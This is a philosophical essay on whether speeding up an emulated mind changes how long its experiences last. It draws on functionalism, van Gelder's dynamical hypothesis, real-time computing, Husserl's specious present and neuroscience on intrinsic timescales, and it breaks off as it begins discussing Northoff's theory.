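# Theories that tie consciousness to physical dynamics in real time, and what they imply about speeding up a mind

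## What does it mean to run a mind faster?

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for copying a mind onto a digital computer. Engineers would scan a particular brain finely enough to record its neurons and the connections between them. They would then use the scan and a theory of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves to write a program, called an emulation, that reproduces the brain's activity in detail. Nobody has done this for a human brain. Philosophers discuss it partly because an emulation's speed would depend on its hardware rather than on the brain's natural pace.

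Suppose a computer emulates a woman's brain for one hour at the speed of the original. She wakes up in a simulated house, makes breakfast and reads. A second computer runs the same emulation from the same starting point, but 1,000 times faster. It computes that hour in 3.6 seconds, and after a full hour it has computed about 42 days of her life. On a common view, she has lived through those 42 days. Several theories of consciousness reject this or accept it only with conditions, because they tie experience to something physical, such as the brain's rhythms, its electromagnetic field, its metabolism or its contact with the world.

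### The step count view

On the common view, which I'll call the step count view, how long an experience lasts for the subject depends on the number of state transitions the computation goes through, however long each one takes. It does not depend on clock time, which is what an ordinary clock beside the machine measures. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose that "Subjective time is proportional to speed of computation." On this view, running the same computation in half the time gives the same experience, in both quantity and quality. They calculate subjective duration by multiplying clock time by speed, so one hour at 1,000 times normal speed comes to 1,000 subjective hours.

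The answer could matter a great deal. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a four-year prison sentence should mean for an emulated criminal. At 1,000 times normal speed, the sentence would last 4,000 years for the prisoner if it were measured by the court's clock, but would be over in a day and a half if it were measured in the prisoner's own time.

The step count view comes naturally to anyone who accepts computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever performs it. Alan Turing's model of computation, the Turing machine, shows why. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a scanner that reads one cell at a time, a finite set of internal states, and a table of rules that determines, from the current state and the symbol under the scanner, what the scanner does and which state comes next.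 A computation is a sequence of configurations, each made up of the tape's contents, the scanner's position, and the machine's internal state. The model does not represent how long the machine spends in any configuration. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains, a silicon chip, a slower device made of vacuum tubes, and an even slower one made of pulleys and levers could all implement the same Turing machine.

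If the right computation is enough for consciousness, the argument goes, then two runs of the same computation produce the same experience, including how long it seems to last. Two runs count as the same computation when they go through the same configurations in the same order, as the slow and fast runs do. So the woman's breakfast still feels an hour long to her, even though the fast machine runs it in 3.6 seconds.

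Most of the dispute is over whether two computations are the same just because they go through the same states in the same order. A functionalist can deny that they are. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point to work by Ritchie and Klein on real-time computing, in which correct timing is part of the task itself. An airbag controller that fires a second late has failed, even if it went through every state in the right order. Someone who thinks of the mind this way can remain a functionalist in spirit and still hold that timing matters. Critics such as Tim van Gelder go further and object to any model of the mind that leaves out time. Campero and colleagues also repeat coauthor Derek Shiller's question about what happens if someone pauses a computation halfway through an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later. On the step count view,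 the pause adds no steps and therefore no experience, so a woman paused while sipping coffee would finish her sip without noticing the interruption.

Anyone who holds this view also has to say which steps count. They have to be changes in the state of the emulated brain, not ticks of the processor. A badly written emulation might use ten times as many processor cycles for each simulated millisecond as a well-written one, and few people would say it had ten times the experience. Counting changes in the brain's state requires choosing a temporal grain, the length of time step at which one describes the system.

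Another argument for the view is based on what the subject could notice. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen describes a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record her neural activity from birth to death, and after she dies, people use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times at different clock speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but every run feels the same from the inside. Many people conclude that the short run contains as much joy and suffering as the long one.

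Mogensen does not think this follows. Calling two experiences indistinguishable requires a way to match the moments of one with the moments of the other. If we match them by clock time, the runs are easy to tell apart, because half an hour in, the fast Simone is middle-aged and the slow one is a newborn. If we match them by experienced time, the argument is circular. Accepting any one-to-one matching does not work either. A mind with almost no memory could feel a perfectly uniform pain for one second or for two. The rule *f*(*t*) = 2*t* pairs every moment of the short pain with a moment of the long one that feels exactly like it, yet the long pain is surely worse. This is a serious problem for the argument from indistinguishability, but less of one for step counting, since at a fixed clock rate the two-second pain takes twice as many steps and so comes out as twice as long.

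### Three kinds of speed-up

"Running a mind faster" can mean at least three things.

In a whole-system speed-up, every physical process in the system, and every input to it, runs *k* times faster. For a living brain with *k* = 1,000, neurons would fire, chemicals would diffuse and blood would circulate a thousand times faster, and everything the person sees and hears would also happen a thousand times faster. A brain rhythm of 10 cycles per second would become one of 10,000. The ratios between these rates would not change. Nobody knows how to do this to a brain, but the thought experiment isolates the question of whether absolute durations matter when the ratios between them are held fixed.

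A clock-rate change is closer to ordinary engineering. The same program runs on the same kind of digital machine, but with more cycles per second. Simone and the woman in the simulated house are both examples. The woman's neurons fire a thousand times as often per second of clock time, but they exist only as numbers in memory. The chip's physical processes don't all speed up with the program, because its transistors switch more often but signals cross its wires no faster than before. A theory that ties consciousness to the machine's physical processes could therefore treat a clock-rate change quite differently from a whole-system speed-up, even though the program goes through identical states in both.

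In a mind-only speed-up, the mind runs *k* times faster while its surroundings keep their ordinary pace. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give the example of an emulation connected to a video camera and run at 1,000 times normal speed. One second outside is 17 minutes for the emulated person, who finishes the morning paper and sends a few emails while a dropped coffee mug falls. An ordinary camera taking 30 pictures a second would give her a new picture only every 33 seconds of her time, and a question that takes three seconds to ask would take her 50 minutes to hear. Sandberg (2018), reviewing trends in computing speed, expects computation to keep getting faster while communication and sensing are already at their physical speed limits. If so, any fast mind that deals with the outside world will face this mismatch.

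The step count view itself predicts a different experience here, because the woman's inputs differ from those she would have received at normal speed, so the program goes through different states. She may well live through 17 minutes for every second, but she spends them watching a mug fall. The claim that she has the same experiences in less time holds only when her world speeds up with her, as the simulated house does.

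### Four things people mean by duration

The length of the woman's breakfast could refer to three quantities. Its clock time on the fast machine is 3.6 seconds. Its felt duration is how long it seems while she is having it. Its judged duration is how long she believes it lasted. People often bring a fourth quantity into the same discussion, her temporal resolution, which is the shortest interval at which she can tell two events apart.

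Felt duration differs from judged duration because someone can be wrong about how long an experience lasted without the experience changing. Mogensen gives the example of someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes, both then and later, that it lasted no more than five. Her mistake doesn't make her any better off. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also distinguish subjective time from a subject's estimate of it. A stimulant can make thoughts race so that more time seems to have passed, but the basic computations in the neurons probably run at about their usual speed.

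Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing how fast time seems to pass from how long an interval seems to last. In *Passage of Time Judgments Are Not Duration Judgments*, Droit-Volet and Wearden (2016) used smartphones to test 14 students and 13 people in their late sixties and early seventies eight times a day for five days. Each time, participants estimated the lengths of three tones, all shorter than two seconds, and then produced tones of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds. They then rated how fast time was passing for them compared with the clock. Neither timing task predicted these ratings, but mood did, with time seeming to go faster when people were happy and slower when they were sad. Only one of 24 tests of whether mood or activity predicted performance on the timing tasks was significant at the 5 percent level, which is about what chance would produce. The paper also cites an earlier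 study in which viewers felt that time went faster during an action film than during a relaxation video, but afterwards judged the action film to have been slightly longer.

The study was small and used very short tones, and Mogensen notes that other work did find a relationship between the two kinds of judgement for longer durations. He also cites a complaint by Wearden and colleagues that people who report "fast time" are often inferring it from a clock that shows a later time than they expected. A rating of time's passage is therefore at best an imperfect measure of felt duration. Still, the results make it hard to treat the apparent speed of time and the estimated length of an interval as one quantity.

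Ratings like these raise a further difficulty for the emulation, because they measure departures from a person's own normal. If we ask the woman in the simulated house how time is passing, she will give the same answer as at normal speed, because the program is going through the same states. If we connect her to a camera pointed at a real kitchen clock, she will say that time is crawling. We can't tell from either answer how much she is experiencing, because an emulation that reproduces her brain's activity also reproduces her reports, and someone who thinks it feels nothing would predict the same words.

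Temporal resolution can also vary independently of the rest. People in accidents often say that time slowed down, but when Stetson and colleagues tested people's vision during a frightening free fall in 2007, they found no evidence that its temporal resolution had improved. Conversely, a mind-only speed-up with a fast enough camera would greatly improve the woman's resolution. A lamp flickering 60 times a second, which looks roughly steady to a human, would give her one flash every 17 seconds. But high-speed cameras also have excellent temporal resolution, and nobody supposes that they have long experiences. Inferring felt duration from resolution requires an extra theory, such as one on which duration depends on the number of perceptual frames.

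### Four possible verdicts

A theory of consciousness can lead to one of four verdicts on a given speed-up.

One possibility is that the subject has the same experience in less clock time. The step count view implies this for a clock-rate change. A theory that rejects step counting could still imply it for a whole-system speed-up, provided that the theory depends only on how the system's rates relate to one another.

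Another is that the subject is still conscious but her experience has a different character, so it no longer makes much sense to ask whether she got 1,000 times as much of the old experience. This is hardly controversial for a mind-only speed-up, since her inputs change, but it is a substantive claim for a clock-rate change.

The speed-up might also have no effect, because the program never determined the experience. On such a theory, the computer's hardware might have some faint experience of its own, but nothing in it would resemble breakfast, so running the breakfast program faster would not give anyone more experiences of breakfast.

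The last possibility is that the sped-up system has no experience at all, because it fails to meet a physical condition that the theory requires for consciousness. A brain might meet the condition at its usual speed but not when sped up. A digital computer might not meet it at any speed, in which case it had no experience before it was sped up either.

### The theories

The theories that challenge the step count view differ over which physical facts matter. In dynamical accounts of cognition, how a process unfolds in real time is part of what makes it the process it is. Other theories connect the brain's intrinsic timescales (the characteristic times over which a region's activity stays correlated with itself) with the specious present, the short stretch of time we seem to experience all at once as now. Theories of discrete perception hold that experience comes in separate frames, perhaps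 paced by brain rhythms, and some of them measure felt duration by the number of frames. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the causal structure of a physical system, whatever program the system is running. Synchrony theories tie consciousness to neurons firing in step.

Electromagnetic field theories place consciousness in the field that brain activity generates. Campero and colleagues report that one proponent, Johnjoe McFadden, expects conventional computers never to be conscious. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff attribute consciousness to quantum events inside microtubules, tiny protein structures within neurons. Biological theories, such as those of Anil Seth and Peter Godfrey-Smith, tie it to how living things regulate themselves or to the complex physical activity of living brains. Enactivists hold that a mind exists only in the continuing exchange between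 an organism and its surroundings, so speeding up the mind alone is the hardest case for them.

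## Is real timing part of cognition, or only the order of states?

The dynamical hypothesis is the view that people and other animals think by working as dynamical systems, not as digital computers. The philosopher Tim van Gelder developed it in the 1990s, partly with the linguist Robert Port. He used "dynamical system" to mean, roughly, a set of quantities that change together over time, such as the positions and speeds of the planets. A rule, usually a differential equation, determines how fast each quantity changes, given the current values of all of them. A Turing machine's rules determine which configuration comes next but not when, whereas a differential equation includes time. If differential equations are the right kind of theory for the mind, the step count view may have left out something essential.

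### The Watt governor

Van Gelder's best-known example is a device for controlling steam engines. A steam engine turned a heavy flywheel, which drove the machinery in a mill. The flywheel's speed drifted whenever the steam pressure or the workload changed, so keeping it steady meant constantly adjusting the valve that let steam into the engine.

A computer could do this job by repeating a series of steps. It would measure the flywheel's speed and compare it with the target. If the two differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. This description gives the order of the steps but not how long they take. But if each round took a minute, the speed would have changed again before the valve moved.

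James Watt's governor has no such steps. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the flywheel speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards. A linkage closes the valve as they rise, so less steam reaches the engine and the flywheel slows down. The arms then sink and the valve opens again. Throughout this process, the engine's speed and the angle of the arms affect each other simultaneously.

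According to Tonneau's summary, van Gelder suggested that cognition is more like a dynamical system without representations than like a digital computer. Some critics reply that the angle of the governor's arms does represent the engine's speed. The governor's lack of natural steps matters more for the question of speed-up. Its arms move through a continuous range of angles, so nobody can count its state transitions without first choosing how finely to divide its motion.

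The hypothesis also needs examples from human behaviour, because a governor is not a mind. *The Place of Time in Cognition* (Weiskopf, 2004) describes an experiment in which the neuroscientist Scott Kelso asked people to wag their two index fingers in time with a metronome. At slow speeds, people could move the fingers either in phase or in opposite phases. Above a certain speed, they abruptly shifted to one preferred pattern. Kelso's model explains the shift with an equation, and no part of the model represents an instruction in the brain to switch.

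### The argument from time

Van Gelder and Port had a more general argument, which both Weiskopf and Mogensen discuss. It goes roughly like this:

1. Cognitive processes always unfold in real time.
2. A fully adequate theory must therefore describe how they unfold in time, and not just which processes occur.
3. Computational models describe a series of separate states and give only their order.
4. Nobody can repair such a model by adding times to it afterwards.
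5. Dynamical models describe change in continuous time.

They conclude that cognitive scientists should prefer dynamical models.

Weiskopf, who rejects the argument, distinguishes two readings of its first premise. On the stronger reading, the mind is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant. Van Gelder and Port think this follows because cognitive processes are physical processes in biological hardware. But even if every mental state is a physical state, a physical change need not change the mental state. If a few neurotransmitter molecules drift slightly farther across a synapse, the brain's physical state changes, but the person may still be thinking exactly the same thing.

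Van Gelder and Port also use tennis as an example. The ball moves through a continuous range of positions, and they think the player needs an equally rich range of internal states to respond to it. Weiskopf answers that the player only has to distinguish the positions well enough to hit the ball, and that much of cognition consists of discarding detail. He adds that neurons send signals as all-or-nothing spikes. But a spike of fixed size can still arrive at any moment, which weakens this last point. Campero and colleagues note that the exact timing of spikes, not just their number, may matter in some cases, such as smell.

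The weaker reading of the premise is that timing affects how well a cognitive system works. For example, a listener who takes too long to parse each sentence will fall behind the speaker. Hardly anyone denies this, so the dispute is about whether a computational model can take account of it.

### Adding time to a computational model

The simplest way to do so is to assign a duration to each basic operation. Dynamicists object that a modeller can choose whatever durations fit the data. Weiskopf replies that scientists fit parameters in most complex models, and that other evidence limits the choice. A second task that uses the same operations should yield the same durations, and so should measurements of neurons. Allen Newell, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, reasoned in this way about how many operations a simple behaviour can involve. For example, if an elementary neural process takes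 10 milliseconds, a half-second response can involve at most 50 in a row.

Dynamicists also fit durations to data. Van Gelder's main example of a dynamical model of thinking was Decision Field Theory, by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend. In this model, a person choosing between two actions considers one pair of anticipated consequences after another, and her preference builds up until it crosses a threshold. To predict how long the choice takes, Busemeyer and Townsend added a parameter, *h*, for the time she spends on each pair. As Weiskopf points out, they set *h* by fitting the model to the data, as a computational modeller would.

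Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, report that two other defenders of computational models, Andy Clark and Gualtiero Piccinini, accept that timing matters a great deal to physical computation, but only because it constrains which abstract computation a physical system carries out. Chris Eliasmith instead adds dynamics to the formal description of the computation itself. Chater and Hahn (1998), in *What is the dynamical hypothesis?*, question the whole contrast between dynamical systems and computers. They argue that all three attributes van Gelder used to identify dynamical systems also apply to Turing machines, and that a narrower definition would leave his hypothesis too vague to be interesting. Van Gelder held that amounts of time play no role in a Turing machine. We could label its steps with names from a telephone directory instead of numbers, and it would behave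 the same way.

These defences have different implications for a fast mind. Zenon Pylyshyn, whose position Weiskopf draws on, held that each act of mentally dividing 256 by 16 takes some time, but that its duration isn't part of what makes it that kind of act. If experiences are like this, a faster emulation has the same kinds of experience, as the step count view implies. Clark, however, also suggested that a brain rhythm might carry information, so that its timing helps determine what the brain represents. Whether a speed-up would then change what the brain represents depends on how the rest of the brain responds to the rhythm. A neuron that responds to 40 cycles per second but not to 20 does so because of its own time constants. If these shorten by the same factor as the rhythm speeds up, the neuron will respond as before.

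Weiskopf also objects to treating exact durations as essential to mental processes. Myelin, which insulates nerve fibres, keeps forming in the frontal cortex until adolescence and speeds up some kinds of processing. If exact durations were essential, a child and the adult she becomes would share hardly any mental states, and psychologists would need separate theories for them. A dynamicist can respond that durations may vary within some tolerance. People do think alike despite small differences in speed, but we can't infer from this whether the tolerance would extend to a factor of 1,000.

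### Deadlines

Philosophers usually define computation without mentioning duration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* describes a simple account on which a physical system performs a computation if its changes of state mirror those in the computation. Stricter accounts add that each physical state must cause the next, or that the system would have gone through the right states if it had started differently. None of these conditions requires a state to last any particular time. The stricter accounts can still distinguish a running computer from a list of its states painted on a wall, a comparison Campero and colleagues raise, because the list has the right order but its first line doesn't cause its second. So a defender of the step count view can require a real causal process, which takes some time, without requiring it to take any particular amount.

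Ritchie and Klein think this leaves out a large part of ordinary computing. Their main example is the version of *Pac-Man* for the Atari 2600, an early home games console. The dots that Pac-Man eats are round in the original arcade game but rectangular in the Atari version, for reasons that involve timing.

Televisions of the period drew pictures with an electron beam that swept across the screen at a fixed pace, one line every 63.6 microseconds. The Atari had no dedicated video memory to store a finished picture, so its program had to tell the graphics chip what to draw while the beam was moving. Engineers had designed the chip to draw backgrounds with mirror-image left and right halves, but a maze of partly eaten dots isn't symmetrical. The program therefore had to load the graphics for the left half of a line, then replace them with the graphics for the right half just before the beam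 got there. It also had to track which dots the player had eaten and convert this record into the awkward format the chip needed. The processor was too slow for the programmers to manage anything better than elongated dots.

Another program could calculate the correct picture for every state of the game and still fail because the beam had already passed. Ritchie and Klein conclude that the deadline is part of the task the Atari performs. Engineers call this a hard deadline, since missing it regularly makes the game unplayable. A late result is useless under a firm deadline, though an occasional miss is acceptable, while under a soft deadline a late result gradually loses its value. An Atari that replaced the graphics too early would also spoil the picture, so meeting deadlines takes more than speed.

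One objection to counting timing as part of the computation is that cost, size and beauty would then count too, since engineers also care about those. Ritchie and Klein answer that an ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, while an Atari that misses its deadlines doesn't do its job. Another objection is that a timeless problem could include the deadline, so that the machine computes both *A* and the time *T* at which it should deliver *A*. But computing *T* doesn't explain how the machine reliably delivers *A* at *T*.

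They use this to draw the opposite conclusion from van Gelder's. If the brain, like the computer that lands an airliner, has deadlines set by the things it interacts with, then the importance of timing supports a real-time computational theory of the mind and doesn't require giving up on computation.

If the Atari's processor ran 1,000 times faster, its program would change the graphics far too early for an ordinary television and ruin the picture, because it times those changes partly by counting processor cycles. If the television also ran 1,000 times faster, drawing a line every 63.6 nanoseconds, each deadline would come 1,000 times sooner and the program would still meet it. The picture would be the same, although a player would also have to be 1,000 times faster to enjoy the game. Ritchie and Klein describe real-time computing as sensitive to absolute time, and for a console connected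 to a standard television it is. But the processor's absolute speed matters here only because the television's speed is fixed. The example gives no reason to think that the task changes when both speeds change together.

### What a speed-up does to a dynamical system

The same is true of dynamical systems in general. Let *x* be the complete state of a system, such as all the voltages and chemical concentrations in a brain, and suppose that it changes according to

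d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*).

Now take a second system that starts in the same state, but in which every rate of change is *k* times greater:

d*y*/d*t* = *k f*(*y*).

The solution is *y*(*t*) = *x*(*kt*). By the chain rule, its derivative is *k f*(*x*(*kt*)), which equals *k f*(*y*(*t*)), as the second equation requires. It is the only solution if *f* is smooth enough for each starting state to have only one possible future. The fast system therefore goes through the same states in the same order and reaches each one *k* times sooner. Relative timing also stays the same, so a rhythm that completes ten cycles during one cycle of another still does.

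Most systems also respond to something outside them. If *u*(*t*) is the input at time *t*, the original equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *u*(*t*)). The fast system follows the same path only if its input at time *t* is *u*(*kt*), which means the same events squeezed into 1/*k* of the time. For example, a light sensor's response might move towards the brightness of a lamp with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. If the brightness rises and falls smoothly ten times a second, the sensor's response varies only about 16 percent as much as the brightness does. A sensor 1,000 times faster would follow the same flicker almost perfectly, but the figure would return to 16 percent if the lamp also flickered 1,000 times faster.

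Internal delays have to shrink as well. If a system's rate of change depends on its state a time *D* ago, a version sped up *k* times follows the same path only if its delay is *D*/*k*. For example, someone adjusting a shower's temperature reacts to a slightly outdated setting because the water takes a moment to travel from the tap. Let *x* be the difference between the actual temperature and the one she wants, with d*x*/d*t* = −*a x*(*t* − *D*). If *a* is 1 per second and *D* is 0.2 seconds, the temperature settles smoothly. If she reacts ten times faster but the water takes just as long to arrive, *aD* rises from 0.2 to 2. She then overcorrects, and the shower swings between hot and cold by more and more, as happens whenever *aD* is greater than π/2, or about 1.57. If the delay also fell to 0.02 seconds, the temperature would settle as before in a tenth of the time.

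Constants of nature can also prevent a system from behaving the same way at a higher speed, as they do with the Watt governor. When its spindle turns steadily, the arms rest at an angle θ from the vertical, where cos θ = *g*/(*l*Ω²). Here *g* is the strength of gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and Ω is the spindle's rate of rotation. If the spindle turns ten times faster, cos θ falls to a hundredth of its value, so the arms swing out almost horizontally and shut the valve. To get the same behaviour at ten times the speed, an engineer would have to make gravity 100 times stronger or the arms 100 times shorter. Similarly, the movement in Kelso's experiment changes because the metronome speeds up while the participant's nerves and muscles keep their usual pace. The movement wouldn't change if her whole body sped up with the metronome.

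If the mind depends on which states a system goes through and on their relative timing, speeding up the system changes the mind only where something keeps a fixed timescale. That could be a delay, a physical constant or an outside input. Outside input is especially important if the exchange with the environment is itself part of the mind. In a living brain, the fixed timescale could also come from the biological processes that Anil Seth emphasises.

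Changing the processor's speed changes the pace of the woman in the simulated house and everything around her by the same factor. An emulation might update her brain's state every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time by adding the change that the equations predict. That calculation doesn't include the processor's speed, and a simulated nerve delay is a certain number of updates. Dynamical theory therefore gives no reason to think that a clock-rate change would alter her mind, if the emulation has one. Van Gelder thought that a digital computer simulating a dynamical system is not itself a dynamical system in his sense. This doesn't imply that the emulation lacks a mind, because he limited his hypothesis to natural agents and took no position on whether a digital computer could think.

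Because the calculation is about states rather than experiences, someone can accept all of it and still think that the duration of pain should be measured in clock time, however much the brain does in that time.

### Does clock time matter because the models leave it out?

Mogensen also considers the functionalist argument that all the simulations of Simone's life must be equally good or bad for her because they carry out the same computation. He replies that this "fetishizes" a well-known limitation of the Turing machine model, which is that it leaves out time. Critics have long raised this limitation as an objection to computational theories of the mind, and defenders have responded by adding assumptions about time. Since consciousness unfolds in time, we should presume that a model of its basis without time is incomplete.

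This rebuttal works because the argument assumes that the model includes everything relevant to Simone's experience, and critics can reasonably question that. But the rebuttal doesn't show that clock time matters. A Turing machine's description also leaves out the computer's temperature, and few people would conclude that Simone's pain is worse on a hotter machine. A model can need durations for some purposes and not for others. The durations Weiskopf would add help predict how quickly someone presses a button. We could also use them to predict that some simulations of Simone take longer than others, which everyone already accepts. To show that a longer run contains more pain, we would need a separate reason to measure pain by the clock.

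A theory of how time seems to Simone has to explain why she hears one note before another and why the second seems twice as long. The order and relative length of the notes are the same in every run, so absolute durations might not be part of the explanation.

Mogensen mentions Ian Phillips's view that an experience can represent a temporal property only by having that property itself. Mogensen calls this view controversial and doesn't rely on it. Its implications for speed-up depend on which temporal properties it covers. If hearing one note as twice as long as another requires an experience that is twice as long, a simulation running at 1,000 times normal speed meets that requirement. But if hearing a chime as one second long requires an experience that lasts one second by the clock, the simulation can't meet it, because its experience is over in a millisecond.

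Even a requirement like that need not rule out consciousness in a computer. Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to digital consciousness by how much they rule out, and they put the claim that physical time matters in the mildest group. This claim conflicts with versions of computational functionalism that define a computation by its steps alone, but engineers could still build a digital machine with the right timing. By contrast, the claim that consciousness needs analog processing would rule out digital consciousness altogether. It is harder to say what the right timing would be for a mind with no outside deadlines. Derek Shiller asks about a computer that takes 1,000 years for each step. If each step covered a tenth of a millisecond of the woman's simulated morning, one second of it would take 10 million years, but everything in her house would slow down with her, so nothing would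 be late.

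## How does the felt present depend on the brain's own timescales?

A mind might need a certain amount of time to produce an experience of the present, even if it has no outside deadlines. Philosophers and neuroscientists who hold this view often begin with Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the study of experience as it appears to the person having it.

### Husserl's three-part present

Someone listening to a tune hears each note as following the one before. She would hear a series of unconnected sounds if each note vanished from her mind as soon as it stopped, and a growing chord if each note stayed exactly as it was. To explain this, Husserl proposed that her experience at any moment has three inseparable parts. The primal impression is her awareness of the note that is sounding now. Retention is her awareness of the last few notes as having just passed. Protention is her expectation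 of what comes next, which is why a wrong note surprises her.

Retention differs from ordinary memory because it is part of hearing a tune in the first place, whereas remembering yesterday's concert brings back something that had left the listener's mind. Cosmelli and Thompson (2007) write that experience always seems to be moving, yet there also seems to be a present moment that is always here. Husserl thought these were two aspects of a single structure.

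His analysis doesn't specify how many seconds the present lasts. A listener running at 1,000 times normal speed could have the same three-part experience, so any limit on speed has to come from a theory of how the brain produces that experience.

### Varela's cell assemblies

The Chilean biologist Francisco Varela proposed one in *Present-Time Consciousness* (1999) and a companion essay, *The Specious Present*. He distinguished three scales of duration:

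- Elementary events take roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds. They include the firing rhythms of individual neurons.
- Complete mental acts, such as recognising a face, take around a second.
- Narratives, in which people connect these acts using memory and language, take around ten seconds or more.

Varela placed the lived present at the middle scale. Groups of neurons in different parts of the brain exchange signals until some of the groups begin firing in step and briefly act as a unit, called a cell assembly. Then the synchrony breaks down and the neurons can join other assemblies. Varela claimed that the lived present corresponds to the time in which an assembly forms, holds together and dissolves. He thought this time depends on which groups take part and how they interact, so the brain doesn't need an internal clock to set it.

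Varela also proposed an explanation of retention. If two people hear the same note at the end of different tunes, their brains will be in different states because of the notes that came before. Varela concluded that the past can shape the present without the brain storing a picture of the past, and van Gelder suggested the same of artificial neural networks that recognise sounds.

The philosopher Rick Grush objected that if being influenced by the past were enough for retention, "every physical system in the universe would exhibit Husserlian retention." A car door may be dented because of a past collision, but nobody thinks the door experiences the collision as having just happened. Grush also argued that a brain state can contain traces of earlier states without the experience it produces containing them. The objection is strong, but it leaves open whether assemblies have some other connection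 with the present.

Dan Lloyd wanted a richer kind of retention, in which the whole previous moment remains available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science* describes how he trained a small neural network on "beeps" that came at random, each followed by a "boop" after a fixed delay. On every cycle, the network received the new sound and a copy of its own previous internal state. It learned to predict when each boop would come. A second network could then use the first network's activity to recover the current input, the next output and, less accurately, the whole previous state.

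Lloyd didn't claim that his network was conscious. But if retention works like this, how far back it reaches depends on the number of cycles, and running the same program on a faster processor wouldn't change what the network retains. In Grush's own model, the brain continually estimates what happened over about the last 100 milliseconds and what will happen over about the next 100. A fast emulation could also represent the same 200 milliseconds of its simulated world in far less clock time.

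Someone who thinks that an experience of change must be spread out over time needn't accept that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that finding information about an interval in a momentary brain state doesn't show that a momentary experience contains that interval. But this view doesn't require the experience to last any particular number of seconds, unless its defender adds that an experience must last as long as the events it presents.

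### Measuring intrinsic timescales

Since Varela wrote, neuroscientists have measured how quickly activity changes in different parts of the brain. They usually start with autocorrelation, which compares a recording with a copy of itself shifted in time. If *y*ₜ is the signal at time step *t*, *ȳ* is its average and *m* is the shift, the autocorrelation is

*r*(*m*) = Σ(*y*ₜ − *ȳ*)(*y*ₜ₋ₘ − *ȳ*) / Σ(*y*ₜ − *ȳ*)²,

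where the upper sum covers only the steps that have a partner *m* steps earlier. With no shift, the result is 1. As the shift grows, the result falls towards zero, quickly for a signal that keeps changing and slowly for one that lingers.

According to *The brain and its time*, researchers turn this curve into a single number by fitting an exponential curve to it, finding the shift at which it falls to half its maximum, or measuring the area beneath it. These methods can give different answers for the same signal. If the autocorrelation follows e^(−*s*/τ), where *s* is the shift and τ is 131 milliseconds, the exponential fit gives 131 milliseconds, while the half-maximum method gives 91.

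The 131-millisecond figure comes from *Neural Intrinsic Timescales in the Macaque Dorsal Premotor Cortex*, a study of a region that helps monkeys plan movements. The researchers counted spikes in 50-millisecond bins during a half-second period before the task began, and 324 of the 328 neurons qualified for the analysis. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 14 to 247 milliseconds, so the timescale can be uncertain even when many neurons are measured.

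Other studies have found a hierarchy of timescales across brain areas. In 2014, John Murray and colleagues reported timescales in macaques of less than 100 milliseconds in a visual area that responds to motion and around 300 milliseconds in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region. A similar pattern appears when people listen to speech. Yulia Lerner, Uri Hasson and colleagues played people a story in its normal order and with its words, sentences or paragraphs shuffled. Early auditory areas responded in much the same way to every version, while areas further along the hierarchy responded consistently only when longer stretches of the story were intact.

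Frontal areas have longer timescales, but not necessarily because they hold longer stretches of experience together. Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Timescales of Intrinsic BOLD Signal Dynamics and Functional Connectivity*, warn that researchers have assumed these two kinds of timescale are proportional without conclusively showing it. The fMRI recordings in *Dendrites contribute to the gradient of intrinsic timescales* also had only one image every two seconds, too few to follow an assembly that lasts one second. And fMRI tracks blood oxygen, which changes slowly, so successive images can look alike even if neural activity has changed abruptly.

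The timescales also change over a person's life. *Cross-species evidence for the refinement of intrinsic neural timescales* (2025) used EEG recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, taken from 161 people aged 10 to 32 over 290 sessions, and concluded that timescales keep changing through adolescence. Any theory that requires absolute timescales has to allow for these changes, as it does for the growth of myelin.

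### Sleep and anaesthesia

If the brain's timescales matter for consciousness, they should change when people lose it. They do, but not always in the same direction. Huang and colleagues gave healthy volunteers increasing doses of the anaesthetic propofol and found that the timescales of their fMRI signals lengthened. They didn't find the same lengthening in patients under deep general anaesthesia or in patients with disorders of consciousness after brain damage.

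*Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny* (2025) compared awake and anaesthetised humans, macaques, marmosets, mice and nematode worms, using more than 6,000 features of the activity in each brain region or neuron. Different anaesthetics had similar effects across the species, including shorter intrinsic timescales. This is hard to interpret as evidence about consciousness because nematodes have only a few hundred neurons. Either the worms lose some form of consciousness under anaesthesia, or the same changes can occur in an animal that was never conscious.

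In the same study, electrical stimulation of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, reversed the changes in anaesthetised macaques and made them responsive again. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, but the stimulation also altered many other things, including how strongly distant regions worked together. One of those other changes might have woken the animals, with the change in timescales as a side effect.

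*Auditory inputs modulate intrinsic neuronal timescales during sleep* (2023) reports that sounds can change the brain's timescales even when people are asleep. This doesn't show that the change can happen without consciousness, because sleepers may be conscious when they dream.

These experiments support the claim that losing consciousness usually disturbs the brain's timing. We can't tell from them whether absolute timescales or the ratios between them matter, because anaesthetics change the speed of some processes more than others. To separate the two, researchers would have to change every timescale by the same factor, which would keep the ratios fixed.

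### Northoff's temporo-spatial theory

Georg Northoff, a psychiatrist and philosopher in Ottawa, gives timescales a larger role than Varela did. In his temporo-spatial theory of consciousness, the way the brain organises its activity across time and space is itself the basis of consciousness. Fast activity occurs within slower activity, like ripples on a wave, and he calls this nesting.

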